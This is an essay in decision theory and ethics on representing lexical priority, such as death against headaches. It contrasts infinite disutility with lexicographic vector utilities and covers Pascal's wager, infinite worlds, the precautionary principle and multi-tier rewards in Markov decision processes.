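The argument assumes that every headache adds the same disutility. Martin Smith (2025), in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, notes that we could instead let the first headache add 1, the second a half, the third a quarter, and so on. The total then never reaches 2, so a death with a disutility of 2 outweighs any number of headaches. But the twentieth person's headache would count for less than a five-hundred-thousandth of the first person's, and Smith objects to valuing different people's well-being differently. The argument also assumes that a single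 number must measure both harms. If we record deaths and headaches separately and compare deaths first, we can rank a death as worse than any number of headaches without giving it infinite disutility.

Infinite disutility also violates continuity, but defenders of lexical priority already reject that axiom. The question for them is whether infinite numbers represent their view correctly.

### Arithmetic with infinity

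The extended real numbers are the ordinary real numbers plus two more, ∞ and −∞. They follow these rules:

- Adding or subtracting a finite number changes nothing: ∞ + 10 = ∞ and −∞ + 10 = −∞.
- Multiplying by a positive probability changes nothing either: 0.001 × ∞ = ∞. By convention 0 × ∞ = 0, so outcomes with no probability drop out of an expectation.
- Two infinities of the same sign add up to the same infinity: ∞ + ∞ = ∞.
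- Infinities of opposite sign have no sum.

The sum ∞ + (−∞) has no finite value. Suppose it were 0. Then 1 + (∞ + (−∞)) would be 1. But if we group the terms differently, (1 + ∞) + (−∞) is ∞ + (−∞), which is 0, so 1 would equal 0. Any other finite value leads to the same contradiction. We could avoid it by declaring the sum to be ∞, but we could equally well declare it to be −∞.

These rules produce harmful ties even when there is no risk. If one death has a utility of −∞, so do two deaths or a thousand. As Smith points out, someone forced to choose between these outcomes could permissibly pick any of them. A death plus a billion headaches also has a utility of −∞, so headaches make no difference once anyone dies. A lexical view ranks all these outcomes. Assigning death a utility of −∞ reproduces that view's ranking of deaths against headaches but loses most of its other comparisons.

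### The doctor and the three drugs

Adding risk makes the ties much worse. In Smith's example, a patient has a disease that will kill him without treatment. A doctor can choose among three drugs. Each cures the disease but might trigger a fatal reaction, with a probability of 0.2, 0.01 or 0.00000001. If the drugs are otherwise alike, the doctor clearly ought to give the safest one.

Let the patient's death have a utility of −∞ and his recovery a utility of 10. The expected utility of the riskiest drug is 0.2 × (−∞) + 0.8 × 10 = −∞ + 8 = −∞. The same calculation gives −∞ for the other drugs and for letting the patient die.

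| Option | Chance of death | Expected deaths among 100 million such patients | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| No drug | 1 | 100 million | −∞ |
| Riskiest drug | 0.2 | 20 million | −∞ |
| Middle drug | 0.01 | 1 million | −∞ |
| Safest drug | 0.00000001 | 1 | −∞ |

All four options are therefore equally good, and the doctor may choose any of them. Lee-Stronach (2018), in *Morality Under Risk*, calls this the permissiveness problem, in which every option is permissible because each has some chance of violating the priority. In his own example, a public official must decide whether to raise the speed limit for self-driving vehicles. A higher limit would please passengers, but she thinks that no amount of passenger satisfaction could justify a pedestrian's death. Pedestrians may die under either limit, though deaths are more likely under the higher one. If a death has infinite disvalue,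 both limits have an expected value of −∞, so the difference in risk does not affect her decision.

Lee-Stronach blames the infinite-value model for this. On a lexical theory, a death is worse than any number of lesser harms, but the theory doesn't have to include a measure of how much worse. Infinite value is only one way to represent that order. He and Smith prefer a list of finite utilities, with deaths on the first tier. On that model, the doctor has to give the safest drug.

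The problem arises only if every option carries some chance of the infinitely bad outcome. An option with no such chance would be better than all the others, however many headaches it caused, which is a different difficulty. But options with a chance of exactly zero are rare. Driving to work might kill somebody, and so might selling a ladder. Many theorists also accept a principle called regularity, which assigns probability 0 only to contradictions. One argument for it is that if you gave rain tomorrow a probability of 0, you would have to regard as fair a bet that costs you $100 if it rains and pays nothing if it stays dry, even though you could lose that bet but never win it. Regularity implies that every act has some chance of leading to a death, since no act logically rules one out, so poisoning a neighbour and bringing her soup have the same expected utility.

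### Why the rule permits everything

Some philosophers describe the doctor's situation as a moral dilemma in which every option is forbidden. Lee-Stronach replies that the expected-utility rule cannot produce this result. The rule permits an option if no alternative has a higher expected utility. All of the doctor's options have an expected utility of −∞, so the rule permits every one of them. Whenever an agent has finitely many options and each has an expected utility, at least one has the highest, and the rule permits it however terrible it is.

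A theory can forbid every available option only if it judges options one at a time. Jackson and Smith define an absolutist theory as one that prohibits acts of some kind because of a property of the act itself, whatever the alternatives are. If that property is having some chance of killing an innocent person, giving any of the three drugs has it, so the doctor acts wrongly whichever he gives. Lee-Stronach calls this view option absolutism and argues that few moral theories, if any, are committed to it. For instance, an absolutist who tells the doctor to give the safest drug is comparing options.

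Infinite values can also lead to a real dilemma when an option has no expected utility. For example, a gamble with an even chance of infinite bliss or infinite torment has an expected utility of 0.5 × ∞ + 0.5 × (−∞), which is undefined, so the gamble is neither better than staying at home, nor worse, nor equally good. Optimisation permits only options at least as good as every alternative, so it forbids both gambling and staying at home, whereas Sen's rule of maximisation permits both.

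### Pascal's wager and the coin toss

The same arithmetic causes trouble for infinite goods. Blaise Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that a rational person should "wager for God", which means living in a way that fosters belief. Hájek (2003), in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, sets out the possible results:

| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | some finite utility |
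| Wager against God | some finite utility | some finite utility |

If you give God's existence any positive probability, wagering for God has infinite expected utility and wagering against has only finite expected utility. Pascal concluded that you ought to wager for God. Critics usually attack his premises, for example by proposing other gods who reward different behaviour, but Hájek grants the premises and shows that the conclusion still doesn't follow.

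Suppose you toss a coin and wager for God only if it lands heads. The expected utility of this plan is half of infinity plus half of a finite number, which is infinite, so the plan is exactly as good as wagering for God outright. Decision theorists call such a plan a mixed strategy because it leaves the choice between two acts to chance. Rolling a die and wagering for God only on a six is just as good, and so is wagering only if your lottery ticket wins next week.

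Antony Duff had drawn a more general conclusion in 1986. Whatever you do, you might end up believing in God, and as long as that chance is above zero, your act has infinite expected utility. This holds even if you go for a beer instead of thinking about the wager, or take up devil worship. Hájek observes that Pascal's argument fails for the same reason it succeeds. Any positive probability multiplied by infinity is infinite, so the exact probability of God's existence doesn't matter, as Pascal wanted, but neither does your probability of ending up a believer.

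In *Mixed Strategies Can't Evade Pascal's Wager*, Monton (2011) defends Pascal by considering what happens after a losing roll. A ticket with a 10% chance of winning $500 is worth $50 before the draw and nothing after you lose. Similarly, the plan of believing only on a six loses its infinite expectation once the die shows a three. You are then an unbeliever facing the original choice, and if rolling was rational before, it is rational again. If you keep rolling, you will get a six with probability 1, so you might as well believe now.

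Hájek had anticipated the point in a note, saying that your expectation is still infinite after the bad roll, whatever you do next. Which of them is right depends on whether you could come to believe without choosing to. If you could, the bad roll leaves you with some chance of salvation and so an infinite expectation. Monton concedes this at the end of his paper and restricts his reply to people for whom belief is a matter of will. He also mentions that, even for them, his reply doesn't rule out the plan of remaining an unbeliever for fifty years and then believing. That plan has infinite expected utility as long as you have some chance of living that long.

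The doctor cannot make a reply like Monton's, because the doctor chooses once and cannot try again if the patient dies. Mixing also works differently when the infinite outcome is bad. In the wager, tossing a coin between a good plan and a poor one is as good as the good plan, but if the doctor had a drug that was certain to be safe, tossing a coin between it and the riskiest drug would be as bad as certain death.

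George Schlesinger suggests breaking Pascal's tie by choosing the act with the highest probability of salvation. By the same rule, the doctor would choose the drug with the lowest probability of death, which is right in his case. But suppose one drug has a 2% chance of killing one person and another has a 1% chance of killing a thousand. The rule favours the second drug, although its expected number of deaths is 10, compared with 0.02 for the first. We could instead minimise the expected number of deaths, but then each death has a finite disutility, and infinite disutility no longer affects the choice.

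Other repairs change the numbers so that a smaller chance of an infinite good is worth less than a larger chance. Paul Bartha does this with relative utilities in *Taking Stock of Infinite Value* (2007). Hájek offers four reformulations, but he thinks every repair of Pascal's argument faces a dilemma. If multiplying the value of salvation by a probability leaves it unchanged, all acts tie. If multiplying does change it, he sees no way to stop addition from changing it too, and then something could be better than salvation. Pascal held that nothing could be better, since "if you gain, you gain all."

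Someone who gives lexical priority to preventing deaths can accept that second possibility. She thinks two deaths are worse than one, so she does not consider a single death the worst thing possible. She needs a scale on which addition always makes a difference.

### Worlds that already contain infinite value

A person can avoid infinite utilities in Pascal's wager by denying that she values heaven infinitely, and a lexical theorist can avoid them by representing utility with more than one number. In *Infinite Ethics*, Bostrom (2011) describes a problem that people who add up value cannot avoid as easily. He calls a world canonically infinite if, for some fixed positive amount, it contains infinitely many things, such as lives, experiences or societies, that are at least that good and infinitely many that are at least that bad. The values of the good things then add up to ∞ and those of the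 bad things to −∞, even if each thing has only finite value.

If the world contains infinite value and infinite disvalue, our actions change neither total, because they add or remove only finite amounts. So neither curing a disease nor spreading one affects the total value of the world. Bostrom calls this infinitarian paralysis. In his example, it would make no ethical difference whether we caused another holocaust or prevented one.

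He argues that we should take the possibility seriously because cosmological evidence suggests the universe is probably infinite, and an infinite universe would almost certainly contain infinitely many happy people and infinitely many unhappy ones. The cosmology is tentative, but the argument needs only some positive probability, however small, that the world is canonically infinite. The expected amounts of good and bad are then both infinite whatever we do. The paralysis affects every actual decision, so we cannot set it aside as a puzzle about far-fetched cases.

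When there are infinitely many people, utilitarianism and finite-weight prioritarianism can both produce Pareto-violating ties, even though neither uses lexical priority. Suppose that the three farmers live in a universe with infinitely many other people, each with a welfare level of 10. If we add up the square roots of welfare levels, the total is ∞ with or without the flood. If we add up −1/*w* instead, each of the others contributes −0.1, and the total is −∞ in both cases. Prioritarianism with finite weights therefore avoids Pareto-violating ties only when the sums are finite.

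The argument does not undermine constraints on what an agent may do to others. But many people who believe in such constraints also think we should help others when no constraint applies, and according to Bostrom, that part of their theory fails.

Averages don't help much either. In a universe that looks roughly the same everywhere on a large scale, we could calculate the density of value by dividing the net value inside a sphere by its volume and letting the sphere grow without limit. This density is finite, but it is the same whether or not Ana floods Ben's and Carla's fields, because the value of saving them is finite and shrinks to zero when divided by the volume of an ever larger sphere.

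We could also avoid infinite totals by discounting the future or by putting an upper bound on utility. *Evaluating the Infinite* argues against this because both would change how we rank alternatives even in finite cases. It attributes the problem to the extended real numbers, which are too coarse to represent our judgements about infinite totals, so a finer number system might do better.

### Comparing worlds person by person

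Another group of repairs doesn't use totals for whole worlds. If the same infinitely many people all have welfare level 2 in one world and 1 in another, both totals are infinite. But everybody is better off in the first world, so it is natural to conclude that it is better.

Bostrom states a cautious principle of this kind. If two worlds contain the same people, and one world is better for every finite group of them, then it is better overall. The principle can also be applied to places or times instead of people, and he calls all of them locations. It does not rank the world without the flood above the world with it, because Ana is at 1 either way, and so the world without the flood is not better for the group that contains only her.

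Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan proposed a stronger rule that ranks the world without the flood higher, even though both worlds contain infinite value. Under this rule, one world is better than another if we can enlarge any finite group of people to a finite group that has a higher total in the first world, and the total stays higher there however many more people we add. In the flood case, we can start with any finite group and add Ben. The group's total is then at least eight units higher without the flood, and the gap never falls below eight as we add Carla and anybody else, because the flood benefits nobody. The rule can also weigh gains against losses. For example, it ranks a world with everybody at 2 above one with a single person at 3 and everybody else at 1, because the first world has the higher total for any group of three or more.

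The rule doesn't rank two worlds when each is better for infinitely many people. Suppose the levels are 3, 2, 3, 2 and so on in one world and 4, 0, 4, 0 and so on in the other. We can always make a group's total higher in the second world by adding more people who are better off there, and higher in the first by adding more of the others. If these were the levels on successive days of one immortal life, we could add them in order, and the running total would be higher in the first world from the fourth day on. But people have no such natural order. The rule also requires both worlds to contain the same people, so it doesn't cover choices that affect who is born.

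Bostrom also complains that such rules rank worlds without measuring how much better one is than another. An agent unsure what her act will lead to cannot calculate expected values from a ranking. Comparing each person's prospects instead of final outcomes answers part of this complaint. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2019), in *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness*, study a version of Strong Pareto that ranks lotteries by each person's preferences among them. The population may be infinite, and individuals' preferences may violate continuity, for example by ranking love infinitely above money. In the doctor's case, the patient prefers the safest drug, and we can assume that nobody else is affected, so the safest drug is best even in an infinite world. This works only if the patient distinguishes between the risks. If his preferences followed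 from an infinite disutility for death, he would be indifferent among the drugs, and the principle would not favor any of them.

### Pareto against anonymity

Person-by-person comparison saves Strong Pareto in infinite worlds, but only if we weaken Anonymity. The ties that Anonymity produces are harmless in a finite population, but Vallentyne (2001), in *Infinity in ethics*, describes a pair of infinite sequences for which this is no longer true. His example concerns value at successive times, but the same sequences can represent people:

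| Person | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | … |
| World B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | … |

1. Person 1 is better off in B, and everybody else has the same level in both worlds. By Strong Pareto, B is better.
2. We can also turn A into B by reassigning A's levels. Give person 1 the level that person 2 had, person 2 the level that person 4 had, person 4 the level that person 6 had, and so on along the even numbers. Then give person 3 the level that person 1 had, person 5 the level that person 3 had, and so on along the odd numbers.
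3. Every level in A now belongs to exactly one person, with none left over, and the result is B. If Anonymity covers reassignments among infinitely many people, A and B are equally good.
4. B cannot be both better than A and equally good.

Full anonymity, which covers such infinite reassignments, therefore produces its own Pareto-violating ties. In the move from B to A, somebody loses everything and nobody gains, yet under full anonymity the two outcomes are equally good. The same is true of some much larger harms. In a world with the repeating pattern 1, 1, 0, reducing the second person in every group of three to 0 would make infinitely many people worse off and nobody better off. But infinitely many people would remain at 1 and infinitely many at 0, so some reassignment of the original levels gives exactly this result.

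Bostrom uses these two patterns to criticise rules that compare worlds place by place. He imagines a hotel with infinitely many rooms, and guests whose welfare is either 0 or 1. The guests can change the pattern from 1, 0, 0 to 1, 1, 0 just by moving between rooms. A rule that compares the hotel room by room counts this as an improvement, although nobody's welfare has changed. Bostrom means a rule that uses the order of the rooms, and he thinks that Vallentyne and Kagan's order-free rule would not rank the two patterns. But if we apply that rule to rooms, it also ranks the new pattern higher, because the new pattern has the higher total in every finite set of rooms that includes room 2.

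We can avoid the problem in the hotel by comparing people instead of rooms, since each guest has the same welfare before and after the move. This doesn't help with worlds A and B, because there we are already comparing people, and person 1 gains. In that case we have to give up either Strong Pareto or full anonymity.

The case for full anonymity comes from the utilitarian idea that everybody counts for one. If we reject full anonymity, we have to accept that A and B differ in value although each has infinitely many people at 0 and infinitely many at 1. But we can keep Anonymity for reassignments among any finite number of people. Such a reassignment leaves their combined welfare unchanged, whereas a Pareto improvement within the group would raise it, so this finite anonymity cannot conflict with Pareto. Finite anonymity still rules out favouring one person over another because of who they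 are, and it lets us say that taking everything from person 1 makes the world worse.

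## Lexicographic expected utility

Infinite disvalue produces ties because it puts deaths and headaches into one sum, and once that sum includes a death, adding headaches doesn't change it. Lexicographic expected utility instead gives each outcome a vector, a list of finite numbers with one for each tier. We average each tier separately over an option's possible outcomes and compare options by their first-tier averages. We move to the second tier only if those averages are exactly equal, then to the third if the second-tier averages are also equal, and so on.

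### Hausner's theorem

Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived expected utility from four axioms: completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. In 1954, Melvin Hausner generalized their theorem by dropping continuity. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) states his result this way: preferences over lotteries satisfy the other three axioms exactly when some vector-valued utility function represents them by lexicographic comparison of expected vectors. If continuity also holds, the vectors need only one entry, which gives von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. The vectors have finite length when there are finitely many basic outcomes, but may need infinitely many entries when there are infinitely many.

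*A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* gives a simpler derivation and traces the tiers to "preference intervals", the gaps between a better lottery and a worse one. Roughly, the gap between no headache and one headache is in the same class as the gap between no headache and a thousand, because a one-in-a-thousand chance of a thousand headaches is as bad as one headache for certain. If every chance of death above zero is worse than a certain headache, the gap between no harm and death is in a higher class.

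Continuity fails, for example, if no harm has the vector (0, 0), a headache (0, −1) and a death (−1, 0). A lottery with a chance *p* of death and otherwise no harm has the expected vector (−*p*, 0). If *p* is above zero, even one in a trillion, the lottery is worse than the headache because its first number is negative and the headache's is zero. If *p* is zero, the lottery is the same as no harm, which is better than the headache. So no value of *p* makes the lottery and the headache equally good, although continuity requires that one does.

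Lexicographic expected utility satisfies independence. Suppose we toss a coin, and heads means death. If tails means no harm, the expected vector is (−0.5, 0), and if tails means a headache, it is (−0.5, −0.5). The first lottery is better, as independence requires, since no harm is better than a headache. A model that gives death infinite disutility violates independence because both lotteries have an expected utility of −∞. That model also violates continuity, whereas the vector model violates only continuity, which is incompatible with strict lexical priority.

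Going back to a single finite number would bring back the harmful ties. The number would have to ignore headaches altogether, because if they had any weight, a headache would outweigh a small enough chance of death. Similarly, Aryal (2025) reports in *Coordinate-Free Utility Theory* that, under continuity constraints, the only utility functions compatible with a lexicographic order are a single function and its multiples.

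### The doctor's drugs again

Smith uses these vectors to rework the case of the doctor whose three drugs all had an expected utility of −∞:

| Option | Expected vector with a death at (−1, 0) |
|---|---|
| No drug | (−1, 0) |
| Riskiest drug | (−0.2, 0) |
| Middle drug | (−0.01, 0) |
| Safest drug | (−0.00000001, 0) |

The first numbers are all different, so the tie disappears and the doctor has to give the safest drug. The other ties of the infinite-value model disappear too. Two deaths, at (−2, 0), are worse than one, and a death with a billion headaches, at (−1, −1,000,000,000), is worse than a death alone. A 1% chance of killing a thousand people, at (−10, 0), is far worse than a 2% chance of killing one, at (−0.02, 0).

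Under lexicographic expected utility, headaches matter even when lives are at risk, provided the risks are equal. If two drugs each kill 1% of patients and one of them also gives the survivors a headache, their vectors are (−0.01, 0) and (−0.01, −0.99), and the doctor should give the drug that doesn't cause headaches. But differences that neither tier includes don't affect the ranking. If both tiers leave out the length of the illness, a drug that cures the patient in a week ties with an otherwise identical drug that takes a year.

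### Is death infinitely worse than a headache?

Smith thinks a headache has moral significance only once the agent has taken appropriate precautions against loss of life, and someone who deliberately kills has not taken them. On this account, a death is not any number of times as bad as a headache, finite or infinite, because the two cannot be compared directly. So (−1, 0) does not represent infinite disvalue, even though no number of headaches outweighs a death.

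Hausner's theorem gives this reading some support, because we can always add a fixed multiple of the first tier to the second without changing the ranking of any two lotteries. For example, death could have the vector (−1, −500) or even (−1, 500) instead of (−1, 0). The second tier matters only when two lotteries have the same expected number of deaths, and the change then adds the same amount to both. So we can't use the second number, or anything else in the model, to work out how many headaches a death is worth.

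"Appropriate precautions" has to mean something very demanding, however. The agent has taken them only when she has made the risk of death as low as her options allow. In the case of the two drugs with a 1% risk of death, headaches decide the choice only because neither drug is safer than the other. If one were safer by one in a trillion, the headaches would no longer count.

Shakerinava and colleagues use the same mathematics but call the outcome on the higher tier "infinitely bad". The two readings lead to the same choices as long as precautions must be this strict, but the rule is easier to relax if we think in terms of precautions, because we can then ask how much precaution is enough. Someone who thinks death is infinitely bad has no obvious reason to neglect even a small chance of it. How much precaution is enough is part of the problem of risk, which the vectors do not solve.

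### The precautionary principle as a lexical rule

The precautionary principle in environmental law resembles lexical priority. Under Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration of 1992, where serious or irreversible damage threatens, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. This wording gives no rule for choosing between two risky options, and some philosophers argue that no coherent decision rule captures the principle.

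Paul Bartha and Tyler DesRoches responded in 2021 with a lexical model, which Bartha later extended with Daniel Steel. Stefánsson (2024), in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, sets out the version on which they mostly focus. Each outcome gets two numbers. The first is −1 if the outcome is a catastrophe and 0 if it isn't, and the second measures ordinary costs and benefits. The expected value of the first number is therefore minus the probability of a catastrophe. The rule has two steps:

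1. Choose the option with the lowest probability of catastrophe.
2. If several options share that probability, choose the one with the highest expected ordinary utility.

For example, suppose a pesticide would bring farmers a benefit of 100 but has a one-in-a-million chance of wiping out the bees, which we count as a catastrophe. Allowing it has an expected vector of about (−0.000001, 100), and banning it has (0, 0). The rule favours the ban, even if the benefit were a trillion. To apply the rule here, a regulator only needs to know that the probability of catastrophe is above zero with the pesticide and zero without it.

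In *Reasonable precaution or unjust discrimination?*, Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne (2023) point out that the model includes ordinary expected utility as a special case. If nothing counts as a catastrophe, every first number is 0 and options are ranked by the second number alone. They add that no separate principle of precaution is necessary, because precaution follows from maximising expected utility once catastrophes have their own tier.

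Bartha and his co-authors defend the model partly on practical grounds. They argue that when probabilities and utilities are too uncertain for a standard calculation, a lexical model may be a good enough approximation and lead to better decisions. Stefánsson finds it very hard to believe that no benefit could outweigh even a small chance of a public health catastrophe. But he accepts that people who use the model might do better than people who attempt a cost-benefit analysis without the necessary information.

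### Catastrophes of unequal size

A first tier with only two values gives every catastrophe the same value on that tier. Suppose a flood that kills ten thousand people and a pandemic that kills a billion both count as catastrophes. If one policy carries a 2% chance of the flood and another a 1% chance of the pandemic, their first-tier expectations are −0.02 and −0.01. The rule selects the second policy, although its expected death toll is ten million and the first policy's is 200.

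The second tier cannot correct this. It may count the pandemic as worse, but it affects the ranking only when the two probabilities are exactly equal. The version that Shakerinava and colleagues use lacks even this tie-breaker, because it gives every unsafe outcome the vector (−1, 0). That is harmless if all unsafe outcomes are equally bad, as they assume. If this version were applied to the flood and the pandemic, the two would tie completely whenever their probabilities were equal.

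In *Trade‐offs and the precautionary principle*, Steel and Bartha (2023) extend the model to several catastrophic risks. According to Stefánsson, they allow several equally bad catastrophes to happen together and have the agent minimise the expected number of catastrophes. They make an exception for "terminal" catastrophes, such as human extinction, after which nothing makes any difference. For these, the agent minimises the probability that one occurs.

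The two measures can give different rankings. Suppose policy A leaves a 10% chance of each of two independent catastrophes, and policy B leaves a 19.5% chance of just one. The expected number of catastrophes is 0.2 under A and 0.195 under B, so B is better if the catastrophes are ordinary. The probability of at least one catastrophe is 19% under A and 19.5% under B, so A is better if they are terminal.

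Steel and Bartha also say that their model can recommend a balanced division of resources between preventing disasters and other concerns. For example, if ten million pounds would buy a city every flood defence that lowers its risk, the rest of its budget could go to schools. But if every further pound lowered the risk a little, the whole budget would go to flood defences.

To distinguish a greater catastrophe from a lesser one, we can use real numbers on the first tier, or add another tier. Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne compare these approaches in a case about blood donation. Health authorities long excluded men who have sex with men from giving blood, because HIV was more common among them and tests cannot detect the virus in the first days after infection. Critics regard the exclusion as discrimination. If infecting a recipient and discriminating against donors are both catastrophes, a first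 tier of −1 and 0 cannot express which is worse. Let *p* be the probability that admitting these donors leads to an infection:

- Anna puts infection on the first tier and discrimination on the second. For her, admitting the donors is worth (−*p*, 0) and excluding them (0, −1), so she excludes them if *p* is above zero at all.
- Bob reverses the tiers. Admitting the donors is now worth (0, −*p*) and excluding them (−1, 0), so he admits them even if an infection is certain.
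- Carmen puts both on the first tier and gives discrimination a value of −*α*, where an infection has −1. She admits the donors if *p* is less than *α*.

Only Carmen's decision depends on how likely an infection is. She can trade one catastrophe against the other because, within a tier, lexicographic expected utility works just like ordinary expected utility. The same approach can compare the flood and the pandemic if each counts on the first tier in proportion to its deaths. The ranking of catastrophes then looks sensible, but it remains unclear which harms belong on the first tier.

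### The edge of the first tier

In *Philosophical Studies*, Stefánsson criticises the model using the example of a government deciding whether to impose a lockdown early in an epidemic. The government counts *x* patients in intensive care as a catastrophe, and its advisers agree that without a lockdown there would be at most *x* − 1. It decides against a lockdown because of the economic gain. Then a fringe expert, known for being controversial for the sake of it, predicts *x* patients. There is a small chance that he is right, so the model now implies that no economic gain, however large, could justify avoiding the lockdown.

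The two predictions differ by only one patient. A defender might reply that hospitals have exactly *x* − 1 intensive care beds, so with *x* patients, doctors have to choose whom to treat. Stefánsson answers that even then only one patient goes without a bed. This may be tragic, but it hardly explains why a government may sometimes risk *x* − 1 patients but never *x*.

Making the threshold vague causes another problem, because the government's preferences can then form a cycle. Suppose each policy in a series leads to one more patient and a larger economic gain than the one before. If one extra patient never turns an acceptable outcome into a catastrophe, the government should prefer each policy to the one before, provided the extra gain is large enough. But the final policy leads to a clear catastrophe, so the government should prefer the first policy to the final one.

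We could say that at some steps it is indeterminate which policy the government should choose. If it may then choose either, it can still cycle through the policies. If it may choose neither, it has no permissible choice when those are its only options. Stefánsson concludes that the model leads to at least one of extreme sensitivity to trivial differences, cycles and paralysis. Cycles would be especially awkward for Bartha and his co-authors, who recommend the model partly because it is transitive and coherent.

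A graded first tier avoids the jump at *x*. If every intensive care patient counts as −1, then *x* patients are only one unit worse than *x* − 1. But no economic gain could then justify a single extra patient, so the jump has moved from *x* to the first patient. Steel and Bartha similarly suggest that, in a triage case, each death might count as a catastrophe. Stefánsson finds this more plausible than a threshold at a large number, but he denies that one death is a catastrophe from the social point of view, which he thinks public policy should take.

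Stefánsson grants, for the sake of argument, that human extinction differs in kind from near-extinction, but the probability of extinction still comes in degrees, so the problem of risk remains. Before CERN, the European physics laboratory, started its Large Hadron Collider in 2008, critics warned that it might create a black hole and end humanity. Stefánsson thinks CERN was right to go ahead, but that nobody could be completely certain the critics were wrong. The lexical rule would therefore have required CERN to abandon the experiment, whatever its benefits.

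### Do the lower tiers ever matter?

In the collider case, one option was assumed to carry no risk. Stefánsson also considers the fact that most real options carry some risk. This doesn't help the model, because the rule still requires choosing the option with the lower probability of catastrophe, however small the difference.

This is also a problem for the lower tiers. If the first tier measures expected deaths, two options will almost never tie exactly, so the second tier will almost never affect a real decision. Suppose a town can hold a festival in either of two parks. The park with better sound is slightly further from the station, and the extra road crossings add one ten-billionth to the expected number of deaths. A lexicographic ranking favours the nearer park, even if its poor loudspeakers would give ten thousand people a headache. Someone who cared only about deaths would make the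 same choice. Adding a second tier removes the harmful ties in principle, and the agent no longer treats other people's losses as worth nothing, but she still imposes them for the sake of minute reductions in risk.

One reply is to make the first tier coarser by rounding the expectation itself. Dividing outcomes into a few categories isn't enough, since the precautionary model has only two and its expectation can still take any value from −1 to 0. If the town rounds the risk to the nearest one in a million, the two parks tie on the first tier and the town chooses the one with better sound. If the sound is equally good too, the exact risk can break the tie on a third tier.

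But rounding conflicts with independence. If option A has a risk of death of 0.4 in a million, and option B has no risk but causes a headache, both risks round to zero, so A is better. A coin toss between A and a third option with a risk of 0.8 in a million has a risk of 0.6 in a million, which rounds to 1. A coin toss between B and the third option has a risk of 0.4 in a million, which rounds to 0. So the coin toss with B is better, although A is better than B. A theory that rounds this way no longer satisfies the axioms from which Hausner derived the vectors.

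Another way to make the tier coarser is to treat options as tied if they are close enough to the best one. Shakerinava and colleagues mention an algorithm by Wray and others that allows each objective such slack. But the choice between two options can then depend on a third. Suppose three options have risks of 0, 0.8 and 1.6 in a million, riskier options are better on the second tier, and the slack is one in a million. With all three available, the agent chooses the middle one. If the option without risk is removed, the middle one becomes the safest, the riskiest is now within the slack, and she chooses the riskiest. This violates Alpha, the condition that a permissible option stays permissible when others are removed.

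A second reply appeals to the agent's ignorance. Smith uses the probabilities that the agent's evidence supports, and these may be the same for two options even if one is in fact more dangerous. A driver who knows nothing about two roads round a lake has no more reason to expect a fatal accident on one than on the other. The risks are equal on her evidence, so she may take the road with the better view.

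Noticing that one road is slightly narrower is enough to break this symmetry. In more complicated decisions, we may know that two economic policies would affect deaths in dozens of ways without knowing which would cause more. By the small-improvement argument, their risks are then incomparable rather than equal, because adding a known one-in-a-billion risk to either policy wouldn't make it clearly the more dangerous one. A lexicographic rule uses the second tier only to break ties in the first, so it doesn't rank the two policies at all.

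Finally, remote possibilities can break ties on the first tier even in choices that seem not to affect it, such as whether to treat the two curable patients in the hospital. Treatment might have a minute chance of leaving one of them worse off than the untreatable patient, and so might withholding it. If those chances differ at all, the options no longer tie on the first tier. The tie is exact only if the description of the choice omits such possibilities.

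Decision models usually do leave them out. These models have a limited number of states and rounded probabilities, so exact ties on the first tier are common and the lower tiers often determine the choice. The objection is therefore weaker against lexicographic utility as a practical tool than against the claim that it tells us what we ought to do given all our evidence.

### Choosing step by step

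Shakerinava and colleagues extend Hausner's theorem from a single choice to Markov decision processes, which model a series of choices. In such a process, the agent's current state and action determine the probabilities of what happens next. Their motivation is AI safety. For instance, a designer may want a system above all to stay inside a sandbox, an isolated environment, and only then to do its task well.

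They add an axiom called Memorylessness, under which what has already happened doesn't affect how the agent ranks the possible continuations, except that after some events nothing further matters. Together with Hausner's three axioms, this implies that we can calculate the value of a sequence one event at a time. We take the vector for the rest of the sequence, transform it in a way that preserves the priority of the tiers, and add a reward vector for the first event.

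Hausner's theorem leaves open how many tiers an agent needs. Shakerinava and colleagues reduce the number to two with an axiom they call Safety First, under which any chance of one particular unsafe outcome makes a lottery worse than every lottery without it. If continuity holds among the safe outcomes, we can assign each safe outcome a vector (0, *u*) and the unsafe outcome (−1, 0). The agent then maximises the probability of staying safe and breaks ties by expected utility given that she stays safe. *Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory* contains a related theorem that also assumes continuity only within a limited set of options.

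In a four-step example, leaving certain states carries a 10% chance of an unsafe outcome. From one state, the agent goes left because it is safer, even though there is a high reward on the right. From another, both directions are equally safe, so she goes right and collects more reward. Reward, the second tier, can affect her choice here because the risk is exactly 10% each time, which allows two directions to tie on safety.

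The value of a sequence has a surprising feature in the two-tier model. Suppose the rest of the sequence has an expected vector (−*q*, *v*), where *q* is the probability that it ends in the unsafe outcome. Putting an event with reward *r* in front of it gives

(−*q*, (1 − *q*)*r* + *γv*),

where *γ* is a positive discount factor. If *q* is 0.1, *r* is 5, *v* is 3 and *γ* is 1, the result is (−0.1, 7.5). The reward of 5 counts for only 4.5, because it adds nothing in the one case in ten that ends badly. If disaster is certain, *q* is 1 and *v* is 0, and the vector is (−1, 0) whatever the reward. Twenty good years followed by a disaster therefore tie with the same disaster tomorrow. If the good years benefit somebody, this is a Pareto-violating tie, which comes from treating all unsafe sequences as equally bad. The more general theorem also allows a version that counts *r* in full, so that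 the twenty good years make a difference.

A policy specifies an action for every state. In an ordinary process with finitely many states and actions and a discount factor below 1, some policy is best from every starting state, involves no randomness and depends only on the current state. As their main result, Shakerinava and colleagues prove that such a policy also exists when rewards are vectors, so its existence doesn't depend on continuity.

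The proof assumes that every tier has a discount factor below 1. In the two-tier safety model, the first tier is an undiscounted probability, so its factor is 1 and the theorem as stated does not cover the model. Discounting that tier would satisfy the assumption, but with a factor of 0.99 the agent would prefer a 1.005% chance of disaster at the next step to a 1% chance now.

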